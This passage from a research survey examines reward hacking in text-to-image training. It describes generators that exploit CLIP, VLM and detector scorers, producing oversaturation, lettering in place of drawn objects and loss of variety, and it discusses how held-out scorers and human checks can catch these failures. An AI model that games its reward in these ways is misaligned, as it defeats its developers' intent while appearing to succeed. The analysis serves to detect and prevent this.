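A style learned from a few prompts can also spread to many others. Black and colleagues trained a generator to raise its aesthetic score, then tested it on 38 animals and 50 everyday objects not used in training. The rise in score carried over very well to the new animals and somewhat less well to objects such as toasters and coffee cups. Clark and colleagues trained on the 45 animals with HPSv2, and the resulting style also appeared in pictures of other subjects.

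They found a clearer failure in a generator trained on a much larger set of prompts with a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. It sometimes drew elaborate, detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. A user may have wanted the painted wolf, but these pictures contradicted the prompt. The same training also greatly improved the content of the pictures. When asked for a raccoon washing dishes, the trained generator almost always drew one, while the original did so less than half the time.

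### Are reward gradients easier to exploit?

Reward-gradient training is plausibly more prone to hacking than policy-gradient training, because the gradient can point towards a feature that no sampled image has shown yet. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce differences that already appear among its samples.

The evidence on speed fits this expectation. The smaller runs by Clark and colleagues, including the aesthetic ones, used 8,000 images (2,000 updates with four images each), and the generator had collapsed by the end. Black and colleagues tested policy-gradient training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four prompts and no KL penalty, using ImageReward as the reward and the aesthetic score as a check. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score had begun to fall on one prompt, "four wolves in the park". They judged the overoptimisation neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and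 the images were still of high quality after 20,000.

But a faster method reaches every stage of training sooner, including the stage where images get worse. Reward-gradient training would therefore look more prone to hacking when the two methods are compared after the same number of images, even if both produced the same images at the same score. None of these experiments ran a fair test, which would train the same generator on the same scorer with both methods, stop at equal scores, and have people compare the images.

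Other results show that policy-gradient training can go wrong early too. FLUX.1-dev developed its lighting and texture problems under a policy-gradient method, after roughly 315 updates. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP score and variety had all fallen by the time DDPO had gained only half a point on the aesthetic scale. Black and colleagues found a milder result, but with a different reward. ImageReward takes the prompt into account, so raising it needn't make a picture less attractive, whereas a generator trained on the aesthetic predictor can stop following the prompt without lowering its score. The scorer may therefore matter more here than the training method.

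Reward-gradient and policy-gradient training seem to produce similar features when the scorer is similar. Reward-gradient training on HPSv2 made Stable Diffusion 1.4's images more colourful, and policy-gradient training on HPSv2.1 exaggerated highlights and contrast in FLUX.1-dev's images. Clark and colleagues also mixed their HPSv2-trained weights with their PickScore-trained weights, and the resulting images were more saturated and more detailed than the original generator's. The added detail fits the fine texture in the later PickScore run. The match is loose because it relies on researchers' descriptions of samples from different generators, but it suggests that the features come mainly from the scorer.

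In Clark and colleagues' experiment with mice and cats, the generator learned to produce a visible cat-like texture. Gradients might also teach a generator changes that people can't see, like the adversarial perturbations that fool CLIP on fixed images. But a generator produces all its images with the same weights, which probably makes a visible texture easier to learn than thousands of separate pixel patterns. The researchers judged the result by looking at the images, so the experiment doesn't rule out hidden changes as well.

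There is therefore good evidence of greater susceptibility in the sense that images deteriorate after fewer training samples, but only weak evidence that they are worse at a given score.

### Developers' accounts of the "AI look"

Outside these experiments, developers have noticed that many commercial generators share a recognisable style, often called the "AI look". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes this look as oversaturated and presents a new model developed with the company Krea as a way to overcome it. The announcement doesn't trace the look to any particular scorer.

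Krea's more specific explanation, as retold on the page *FLUX 1 Krea*, is that the LAION aesthetic predictor favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Developers often use such predictors to choose training images, so a generator could pick up these features from its data even if nobody used the predictor as a reward.

Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, make a similar argument about a later model. They write that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default styles, and that filtering training data by aesthetic or quality scores introduces hidden biases. For example, a quality scorer may reject a photograph for motion blur or softness that the photographer intended. They also blame AI-generated training images, which they say bias a generator's output even in small proportions.

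A third explanation is that developers collect preferences from people with different tastes. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), notes that draw on Krea's work, warns that mixing these tastes leads back to the AI look, with simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and less varied colour. To see how this could happen, suppose half of all users like a colour saturation of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and each person's liking falls with the square of the distance from their favourite. A scorer that averages everyone's liking gives its highest score to 0.5, even though no user likes that value best.

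Averaging can explain blandness but not oversaturation, because the best compromise in the example always lies between the two groups. Exaggerated highlights like those in the HPSv2.1 run must have another cause, such as a scorer that keeps rewarding contrast beyond the range people like. The "AI look" may therefore be several problems with different causes.

These accounts are uncontrolled observations. A controlled test would train two copies of a generator, one on a full dataset and the other on the same dataset filtered by an aesthetic predictor, and then ask people which copy's images had the AI look. The companies were also promoting models with a distinctive style, which gave them a reason to criticise the usual one. They don't object to all narrowing of a generator's range. *FLUX 1 Krea* describes mode collapse, a loss of variety that researchers usually treat as a failure, as useful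 for steering a model towards the images its developers consider ideal.

Lee and colleagues at Krea also still used automatic quality and aesthetic scores to remove extremely poor images from the training data, but they did not train the generator more often on high-scoring images.

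## Training against vision-language models and detectors

A vision-language model can describe what an image shows, and an object detector can count the objects in it. Strong colours alone should therefore be less likely to get a high score from either than from a scorer built on CLIP. Generators trained to score well on them have still learned shortcuts, often of a different kind.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

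In 2023, Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a reward from the VLM LLaVA. Their prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. LLaVA wrote a short description of each image, and the reward was the recall version of BERTScore, which measures how much of the prompt the description covers:

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\ u_i\cdot v_j.$$

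Here $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are vectors for the words of the prompt, and the $v_j$ are those for the words of the description. Each prompt word's score depends on its closest match in the description. Extra words in the description lower the reward very little, so an object that nobody asked for lowers it noticeably only if LLaVA mentions that object in place of something in the prompt.

The images came to fit their prompts much better. The original generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because no image would have earned a useful reward. Its images for that prompt improved because of what it learned from other prompts. The improvement also carried over to new activities, such as taking an exam.

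Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons or artwork, although the reward had no term for style. Black and colleagues suggest two reasons. In the generator's original training data, pictures of animals doing household chores are probably more often cartoons than photographs, so the generator may learn the style as it learns to draw the chores. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise the content of a simple cartoon more easily and so give it a higher reward. Only the second explanation involves a bias in the scorer. Comparing LLaVA's rewards for photographs and cartoons of the same scenes would help to separate the two, but Black and colleagues report no such test.

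The reward failed more plainly on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, where the generator wrote the number into the picture instead of drawing that many. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Nobody designed this typographic attack, but it works like the labels that make CLIP misclassify objects in photographs.

DDPO uses no gradients from the scorer, so the generator must have produced letter-like shapes by chance and then learned to make them more often. It didn't need to spell correctly, because LLaVA accepted a rough approximation. Black and colleagues illustrate the failure with sample images but don't report how often it happened. LLaVA and Stable Diffusion 1.4 are now old. Newer judges are better at telling a written word from the object it names, but newer generators also spell far better, which makes the trick easier.

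### Four rewards for the same generator

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compares several kinds of scorer on one generator. Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They gave it four different rewards in separate runs of about 3,000 steps:

- HPS, a preference scorer built on CLIP
- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in a text
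- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

They tracked eight scores during training. HPS, the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and the quality scorer DeQA mainly measure how an image looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure how well it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward, another VLM, measures both.

Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised their own scores and lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains.

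The HPS run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, so Hong and colleagues plot only the part before that. The collapse counts as reward hacking if the generator was exploiting HPS and the HPS score kept rising, but not if training broke down and the HPS score fell along with the others.

Sample images from before the collapse already showed vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding Grounding DINO didn't remove them. The generators trained on Grounding DINO or ORM instead drew simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre, and their images were less varied and less realistic.

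The same training looks better on a benchmark called WISE. GPT-4o judged how realistic the images looked and how well they matched prompts that require some general knowledge, such as one asking for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The table gives the results for Janus-Pro models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Fit to prompt, 1B | Realism, 1B | Fit to prompt, 7B | Realism, 7B |
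|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward improved the small generator on both measures, including realism. HPS made the large generator worse on both, although GPT-4o's score for its aesthetic quality rose from 0.553 to 0.653. Similarly, training on a preference scorer had done less visible harm to the weak generator Wan2.1 than to FLUX.1-dev.

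These results don't fit the claim by Hong and colleagues that a mismatch between scores directly reveals reward hacking. After training on Grounding DINO, the small generator scored lower on HPS and DeQA, but GPT-4o rated its images as more realistic. GPT-4o is also an automatic judge and may be wrong, but a fall in one automatic score doesn't show that people would like the images less.

### Broken objects and tied scores

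Hong and colleagues found the same kind of flaw under all four rewards. The generators drew distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers describe this as a loophole that the generator exploits.

The evidence that training neglected these artefacts is stronger than the evidence that it caused them by exploiting the rewards. Hong and colleagues built their own detector for such artefacts, and its score didn't improve meaningfully under any of the four rewards, which shows that training failed to remove the flaws. The original Janus-Pro may have drawn broken rackets too, so showing that training caused the flaws would require counting them before and after training.

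A separate test measured whether scorers prefer an intact image to a broken one. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt, and used human judgement to label them. A scorer earned one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{clean image higher} + \tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{202}.$$

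The last column below leaves out the ties.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
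| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Guessing would give 0.50, with a margin of about 0.07 either way for 202 pairs, so HPS and DeQA are no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor is worse than chance, which suggests that it rewards some feature that was more common in the flawed images.

HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM have similar accuracy but make different errors. HPS ranks every pair and gets nearly half of them wrong. Grounding DINO and ORM give the same score to both images in more than 70% of pairs and usually rank the rest correctly. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", both of them gave the maximum score to the clean image and the flawed one. HPS scored the flawed image slightly higher, at 0.2893 against 0.2878 for the clean one.

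Tied scores affect training methods that compare images within a group. Suppose four images score 1, 1, 1 and 0 because the last one lacks the hat. The first three each receive an advantage of 0.58 and the last receives −1.73. If one of the first three shows a broken table, the update reinforces it as much as the other two. A scorer with many ties therefore doesn't penalize such flaws, while one like the aesthetic predictor may reward them. When all four images contain the right objects, they receive the same score and the generator learns nothing from the group. These ties may help explain why training on ORM or Grounding DINO ran for 3,000 steps without the collapse that followed training on HPS.

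### A detector that expected a different bear

Detector rewards can also teach a generator something useful. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO. The reward gave separate credit for each object's count, colour and position. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts not used in training, and counted an image as correct only if it earned full credit.

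The share of correct images rose from 51% to 91%. For prompts about position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", it rose from 16% to 94%. On 31 of those prompts, the original generator failed in all 32 attempts, while the trained one succeeded 93% of the time. The original often drew both objects for these prompts, but when it did, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

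The detector that supplied the reward also scored this test, and no people checked the results. But the human labels in Bhatnagar's study of best-of-N selection also showed a large gain on position prompts. The detector's scores may overstate the gain, but most of it is real.

The improvement came with less variety. The average difference between images for the same prompt, measured with the vision model DINOv2, fell by a third. Part of that fall is harmless, because images that don't match the prompt differ from one another in more ways than images that match it.

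Zhang and Liu also tested a version trained on the same reward without a KL penalty. Its overall result was almost the same, with 92% of images correct, but the results for some prompts changed completely.

| Prompt | Original generator | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a purple bear" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "a brown orange" | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "a white sandwich" | 28% | 84% | 3% |

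The original generator drew the purple bear as a toy. The detector has separate classes for "bear" and "teddy bear", so it marked all of these images as wrong. When Zhang and Liu scored them against the "teddy bear" class, they all passed. The generator still drew a toy after training with the KL penalty, but it drew an animal after training without it. This switch raised the score for the prompt from zero to its maximum, although the original toy bears were also a reasonable answer.

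The version without the penalty also put every image on the same pale background and gave images from the same prompt nearly identical compositions. Zhang and Liu call this a drift that the reward doesn't detect. But the reward may have encouraged it, because a detector may find an object more reliably when there is little else in the picture. One could test this by pasting the same objects onto plain and busy backgrounds and comparing the scores.

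### Preference scorers without CLIP

HPSv3 has the same purpose as HPSv2 but uses the 7-billion-parameter VLM Qwen2-VL in place of CLIP. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared such scorers on four collections of human choices. HPSv3 matched the human choice 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for HPSv2 and 69.5% for PickScore.

Although HPSv3 is more accurate, *FAIL* (2026) reports that reward-gradient training on it alone led to severe reward hacking, with oversaturated colours and unnatural high-frequency artefacts. Other researchers saw much the same features when they trained generators on HPSv2.1 and PickScore.

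The evidence consists of sample images, which *FAIL* uses to show that its own training method reduces the problem. It doesn't measure saturation or texture, or include a human comparison of the images. However, when training on HPSv2.1 gave FLUX.1-dev's images exaggerated highlights and contrast, the model's HPSv3 score also rose, which lends some support to the claim about colour.

Liu and colleagues built a third kind of preference scorer, DiNa-LRM, from a diffusion model. It adds noise to the generator's internal representation of an image, then computes a score from features inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, the collection of human choices used to train HPSv3. Its scores matched human choices 71.5% of the time on the four collections, slightly better than the CLIP-based scorers.

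They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this score with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO and tracked PickScore as a held-out scorer. Both scores rose at first. Later, PickScore levelled off or declined, while the training score fluctuated or reached a plateau. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic picture.

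Liu and colleagues noticed that the scorer tends to favor images with people in them, which would explain the unrequested people. Adding a person to a picture of an empty landscape is clearly an error. The anime style is harder to judge because the prompts didn't specify a style and some users may prefer it. Liu and colleagues present both changes as representative failures but don't report how common they were.

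The noise may explain why the problems concern content and style instead of texture. During training, the scorer evaluated a mixture of 60% image and 40% noise, which hides much of the fine detail but leaves a human figure or a drawn outline recognisable. Added grain therefore can't raise or lower the score much. Liu and colleagues also warn that scoring the internal representation may miss flaws that appear only in the pixels.

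HPSv3 and DiNa-LRM learned from much the same human choices, but the generators trained on them went wrong in different ways, so the choices alone probably don't determine which features a generator exploits. The comparison is loose, because the HPSv3 run used reward gradients and the DiNa-LRM run did not.

### Whether VLM judges are harder to exploit

The clearest pattern in these experiments is that the style of the pictures depends more on the scorer's task than on its underlying network. Generators trained against scorers that check what an image contains tend to produce simple pictures. LLaVA's descriptions led to cartoons, ORM and Grounding DINO to plain scenes with central objects, and the Flow-GRPO detector, when used without a KL penalty, to pale backgrounds. HPSv2.1, built on CLIP, and HPSv3, built on a VLM, both learned from people's preferences, and both led to garish pictures.

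A simple picture is usually less of a problem than a garish one, which is some reason to prefer a VLM that checks the prompt. ORM was also the only single reward in the WISE results that raised the realism of both sizes of Janus-Pro. But GPT-4o judged the realism, and two VLMs may overlook the same errors, as happened in Bhatnagar's experiment.

There is little sign that VLMs trained on preferences offer extra protection against exploitation. HPSv3 predicts human choices better than HPSv2, but by less than five percentage points on average, and it still gets one pair in four wrong. If those errors mostly favour saturated images, training can exploit them even if average accuracy is high.

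None of these experiments isolates the effect of replacing CLIP with a VLM. That would require tuning both on the same human choices, training the same generator against each with the same method, and having people compare the images at several points in training. Current evidence suggests that VLM judges fail in different ways from CLIP when they are asked a different question, but it is unknown whether they also take longer to exploit when asked the same one.

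### Whether a larger judge is safer

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, claim that large VLM judges resolve the problem of reward hacking. They built judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters from the VLM family InternVL. Each judge compares a new image $x$ with a reference image $x_{\text{ref}}$ for the same prompt $c$, and the reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new one is better:

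$$r = P(\text{yes} \mid x_{\text{ref}}, x, c).$$

The reference images come from the generator before this training. It makes several candidates for each prompt, up to 16 in the largest test, and the judge picks the best by comparing them in pairs. Wu and colleagues then train the generator with reward gradients. After training, people check whether its images show the main elements of 240 test prompts.

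| Size of judge | Accuracy on other collections of human choices | Fit to prompt, FLUX.1-dev | Fit to prompt, Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

These human results are good evidence that training against larger judges improves generators more, at least in how well images fit the prompt. The benefit depends strongly on the generator. Going from the smallest judge to the largest added 9.9 points for Seedream 3.0, a model from the researchers' employer, ByteDance, but only 2.9 points for FLUX.1-dev.

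These results are weaker evidence about reward hacking. A generator can draw every requested object and still use garish colours or add strange textures, which this test doesn't penalise. The results also come from the end of training. Testing whether a judge resists exploitation would require human ratings throughout a long run, to see whether they start to fall while the judge's score keeps rising.

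Wu and colleagues base the claim about hacking on how much the rewards vary late in training. The rewards settled into a narrow range with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter judges but stayed spread out with the 26-billion-parameter judge. Wu and colleagues interpret a narrow range as a sign that the generator has collapsed to uniform, high-scoring images, and a wide one as a sign that it is still exploring.

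Reward variance is a poor measure of either, because it can be much higher for a generator that has lost all variety than for a varied one. A generator that makes one fixed picture per prompt, scoring 0.2 on half the prompts and 0.9 on the rest, has a reward variance of 0.12. A generator that makes many different good pictures, with scores spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, has a variance of about 0.0008.

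The reward is also a probability, so its variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the average reward. At an average of 0.95 the limit is 0.048, and at 0.6 it is 0.24. If a judge readily gives high rewards, their variance will therefore be small near the end of training, whether the generator has exploited the judge's errors or improved its images. The rewards from the largest judge may have varied widely only because its standard was harder to meet.

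Wu and colleagues similarly compare two 2-billion-parameter judges, one that answers "yes" or "no" and one with an added output layer that computes a score directly. Rewards from the yes-or-no judge varied more, which they take as a sign of robustness. But that judge's reward is a probability and the other's is an unrestricted score, so the variances aren't directly comparable. In a test with 8-billion-parameter judges, human ratings of fit to the prompt differed by less than a point between the two designs when neither used a reference image: 71.6 against 70.8 for FLUX.1-dev, and 81.0 against 80.7 for Seedream 3.0.

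It is still plausible that larger reward models help. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, larger proxies reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In some image tests, size has brought little benefit. When Bhatnagar replaced a VLM judge with one four times as large, the larger judge passed almost as many of the wrong images selected by another VLM as the smaller one had. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt their diffusion-based scorer on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev instead of a 2-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 69.9%. They suggest that their method of reading features from the larger network needed more tuning, and that the quality of the human preference data may matter more than size.

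## Checking the score against people and held-out scorers

Every scorer makes errors, so developers need a way to notice when training has begun to exploit them. They usually check with a held-out scorer, which evaluates the images but never supplies the training reward. If the held-out score falls while the training score keeps rising, either one scorer is misjudging the new images or the two measure different things. Finding out whether people like the images less requires human judgements, which cost more to collect.

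### A composite of three scorers

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, combined three held-out scorers into what they call a gold score. For each scorer $k$ they divided the average score after training by the average before it, then took the mean of the three ratios:

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{s_k(\text{trained})}{s_k(\text{original})}.$$

A value below 1 means the scorers, taken together, rate the trained generator lower than the original. The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on three rewards, all without a KL penalty.

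| Training reward | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| Object counts, colours and positions | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Lettering | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

On the first two rewards, the training score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 for objects and from 0.58 to 0.94 for lettering, while the scores from all three held-out scorers fell. In sample images from the lettering run, the letters took up more and more of the picture until little else remained, which is consistent with the lower held-out scores.

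In the PickScore run, the composite score rose to 1.16, but Wang and colleagues saw nearly identical faces from different starting noise and bodies with distorted proportions. Scorers that rate one image at a time can't detect repeated faces, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that they often miss distorted bodies too. Adding more of these scorers to the composite may therefore not help.

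The size of the composite also means less than its direction, because scores learned from human choices have no natural zero. In the PickScore run, the ImageReward score rose from 1.06 to 1.40. If every ImageReward score were 10 higher, it would still rise by the same amount, but the composite would drop from 1.16 to 1.07. It is safer to count how often each scorer prefers the trained generator's image to the original's for the same prompt, because the count doesn't depend on the zero point.

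### Shared backbones and independent judges

PickScore and HPSv2 both started from OpenCLIP-H, so they may overrate the same images. Suppose the training score is true quality $q$ plus a shared error $u$ and an error of its own, and the held-out score is $q$ plus $u$ plus a different error. If training leaves the held-out scorer's own error unchanged, the held-out score changes by

$$\Delta q + \Delta u.$$

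If quality falls by 0.1 and the shared error grows by 0.3, the held-out score rises by 0.2 and appears to confirm the improvement.

PickScore and HPSv2.1 don't share all their errors. When FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv2.1, its PickScore fell. A shared CLIP error also can't explain all the gains in the PickScore run above, because scores rose on both ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, and UnifiedReward, which is a VLM. But scorers with different backbones may still score images similarly because they were trained on similar human choices.

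An independent VLM isn't necessarily a good check either. *Semantic-First* (Wang, 2026) trained FLUX.1-dev to give a scene a chosen mood, specified by how pleasant and how arousing it should be. Half of the reward came from CLIP-based networks that estimated the mood, and half from the CLIP score for the prompt. Wang then had the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B estimate the mood without access to the target or the prompt. Wang also used TIFA, which checks whether an image matches its prompt by having another model answer questions about the image, and had thirty people rate images from 1 to 5.

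| Measure | Before this training | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Error in pleasantness, training scorer | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Error in pleasantness, Qwen | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Accuracy on questions about the prompt (TIFA) | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| People: match to the mood | 3.67 | 4.22 |
| People: content preserved | 3.95 | 3.02 |
| People: overall preference | 3.72 | 3.19 |

People noticed an improvement in mood, but Qwen's scores showed little of it. TIFA barely fell, while people's ratings for preserved content dropped by almost a point. Part of that difference may come from the choice of images, because people saw only the most extreme moods and the neutral one, while TIFA was averaged over 25 targets. Wang gives no confidence interval for this comparison. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the fall of 0.53 in overall preference has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way.

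Training strengthened the images' mood but weakened their content, and people disliked the change. The CLIP score reflected the loss of content, falling from 29.3 to 27.3 (on a scale multiplied by 100) even though it supplied half of the reward. Separate curves for the two halves of the reward would have shown this tradeoff, which was not visible in the total.

### When people judged the lettering

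In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison between people and a held-out scorer on the same training runs. They trained FLUX.1-dev to render text, with an automatic text reader as the reward, and then chose 20 sets of images at random. Each set contained one image from the original FLUX.1-dev, one from a version trained with their own method, and two from versions trained with Flow-GRPO, one stopped at a text score of 0.87 and the other at 0.95. Twenty-one people picked a winner in each set for text accuracy, fit to the prompt and general quality, or declared a tie among the trained versions.

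| Generator | Text score | Quality | Fit to prompt | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 33.10% | 26.67% | 1.90% |
| Flow-GRPO, stopped early | 0.87 | 17.86% | 16.90% | 3.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained longer | 0.95 | 8.09% | 9.52% | 6.19% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.81% | 33.10% | 5.48% |
| Tie among trained generators | – | 7.14% | 13.81% | 82.62% |

People judged the text almost equally accurate at text scores of 0.87 and 0.95. The text reader scores large, upright letters higher than slanted ones that people can easily read, so later training mostly made the text easier for the text reader to read. The pictures also got worse. People chose images from the run that reached 0.95 far less often than the untrained generator's, on both fit and quality, and that run would still be behind if every tie were counted in its favor.

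The 420 votes on each question aren't 420 independent comparisons, because all 21 people judged the same 20 sets. With $m$ votes per set and a correlation $\rho$ between votes on the same set, $N$ votes carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 would leave only 60. Even then, the 25-point gap in quality would have a margin of about 15 points, so it is probably real. The 17-point gap in fit would have about the same margin and is less secure.

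UnifiedReward's ratings of the same generators, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed much less. Between the untrained generator and the 0.95 run, its rating for fit to the prompt fell from 3.26 to 3.12, coherence from 3.76 to 3.71 and style from 3.26 to 3.05. At a text score of 0.87, its rating for fit had risen to 3.29, although people already chose the untrained generator more often on that question. The correct lettering, which people judged separately, may have raised UnifiedReward's rating for fit.

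A small drop in the average mark can accompany a large change in preferences. If the difference in marks between two images for the same prompt typically varies by 0.2, an average drop of 0.14 means that UnifiedReward gives the original the higher mark about 76% of the time. If it varies by 0.5, the figure is about 61%. Wang and colleagues report only averages, so their results can't show whether UnifiedReward's rankings differed from people's or whether it used a narrow part of its scale.

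They also built a "corrected" score from the text score $r$ and the average of UnifiedReward's three marks, $\hat u$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2.$$

The score peaked and then declined as Flow-GRPO training continued, so it can help in choosing when to stop. But the 0.95 run still scored 0.48, above the untrained generator's 0.45, because its better lettering outweighed the damage under this formula. That ranking depends on the arbitrary constant 3, and subtracting 3.2 instead would put the 0.95 run below the untrained generator.

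Wang and colleagues left UnifiedReward's score for how well an image matches its prompt out of the formula for training on objects and their positions. The score kept rising even as backgrounds disappeared, because prompts such as "a photo of two trains" don't mention a background. A held-out test therefore needs prompts that describe more than the training reward measures.

### Designing a periodic human check

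Developers can catch a decline during training by repeating a human check on saved versions of the generator, known as checkpoints. They would fix a set of prompts before training, then generate images from each checkpoint and from the reference model using the same starting noise. Raters would see each pair of images in random order, without knowing which model made which. They would answer separate questions about content and attractiveness, because a single overall vote can hide a loss of content when the images become more attractive.

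Raters judging how well an image fits its prompt should consider style, and they should be asked about realism only when the prompt requests a photograph. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter generator FLUX.2-dev in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, and it sometimes replaced a requested storybook illustration with something close to a photograph. Raters asked which image looked more realistic would have chosen the near-photograph, even though it ignored the requested style. Raters also need to see several images for the same prompt side by side to detect repeated faces or compositions.

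The number of comparisons determines how small a decline the check can detect. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin for $n$ independent comparisons is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

With 360 comparisons, as many as there were samples in the human test of RA-GRPO, this is about 5 points either way. Having a good chance of detecting a difference takes more. If one generator truly wins a fraction $0.5+\delta$ of comparisons, detecting that with 80% power, meaning that four checks in five would find it, requires about

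$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{\delta^2}.$$

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 65% | 87 |
| 70% | 49 |

A small check can reveal a collapse but usually misses a gradual decline. If the reference model's true win rate were 55%, a test with 100 comparisons would fail to detect its advantage about five times in six. *GRPO-Guard* compared its method with ordinary training using 100 pairs on each of two tasks, which is enough to detect a large difference. But it didn't include the original generator in those comparisons, so they can't show whether training made it worse.

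These numbers assume one vote per pair and no ties. Adding more prompts is usually better than adding more raters for each prompt, since 39 people judging the same 20 pairs provide 780 votes but cover only 20 prompts.

Developers should set a stopping rule before the first check. One option is to stop if the reference model wins significantly more often on either fit or quality. If developers run five independent checks and test each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Testing each at 1% lowers this to about 5%, but detecting a true 55% win rate then takes roughly 1,170 comparisons per check.

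Raters who compare checkpoints only with the reference model also notice a decline late. If one checkpoint beats the reference model 65% of the time and the next only 58%, training has already done harm, even though the generator still looks better than the reference model. Raters should therefore also compare each new checkpoint directly with the best one so far. Estimating the decline from two separate win rates against the reference model would take about twice as many comparisons per checkpoint for the same precision.

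### Checkpoints judged by VLMs, finished models by people

Ban and colleagues followed much of this design but used VLMs as judges instead of people. Most of them work at Arena, which runs a public site for comparing AI models. They compared FLUX.2-dev after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 rounds of training with the original model on 1,000 fixed prompts, showing each pair of images in both orders. When they trained only on a preference scorer, the training score kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then declined. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the best checkpoint from each run and GPT-5.4 to judge it again. The table gives win rates against the original model.

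| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's own preference scorer | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Combined reward with Arena's scorer | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Combined reward with PickScore | 62.6% | 62.3% |

The combined reward adds a VLM's answers to questions about the prompt, and its rows show the average of two separately trained models. The judges' ratings all indicate that it improved the generator, but they differ on training with preferences alone. Gemini rated the Arena run above the PickScore run, and GPT-5.4 did the opposite. The sampling margin for 1,000 prompts is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 9-point difference between judges on the same images.

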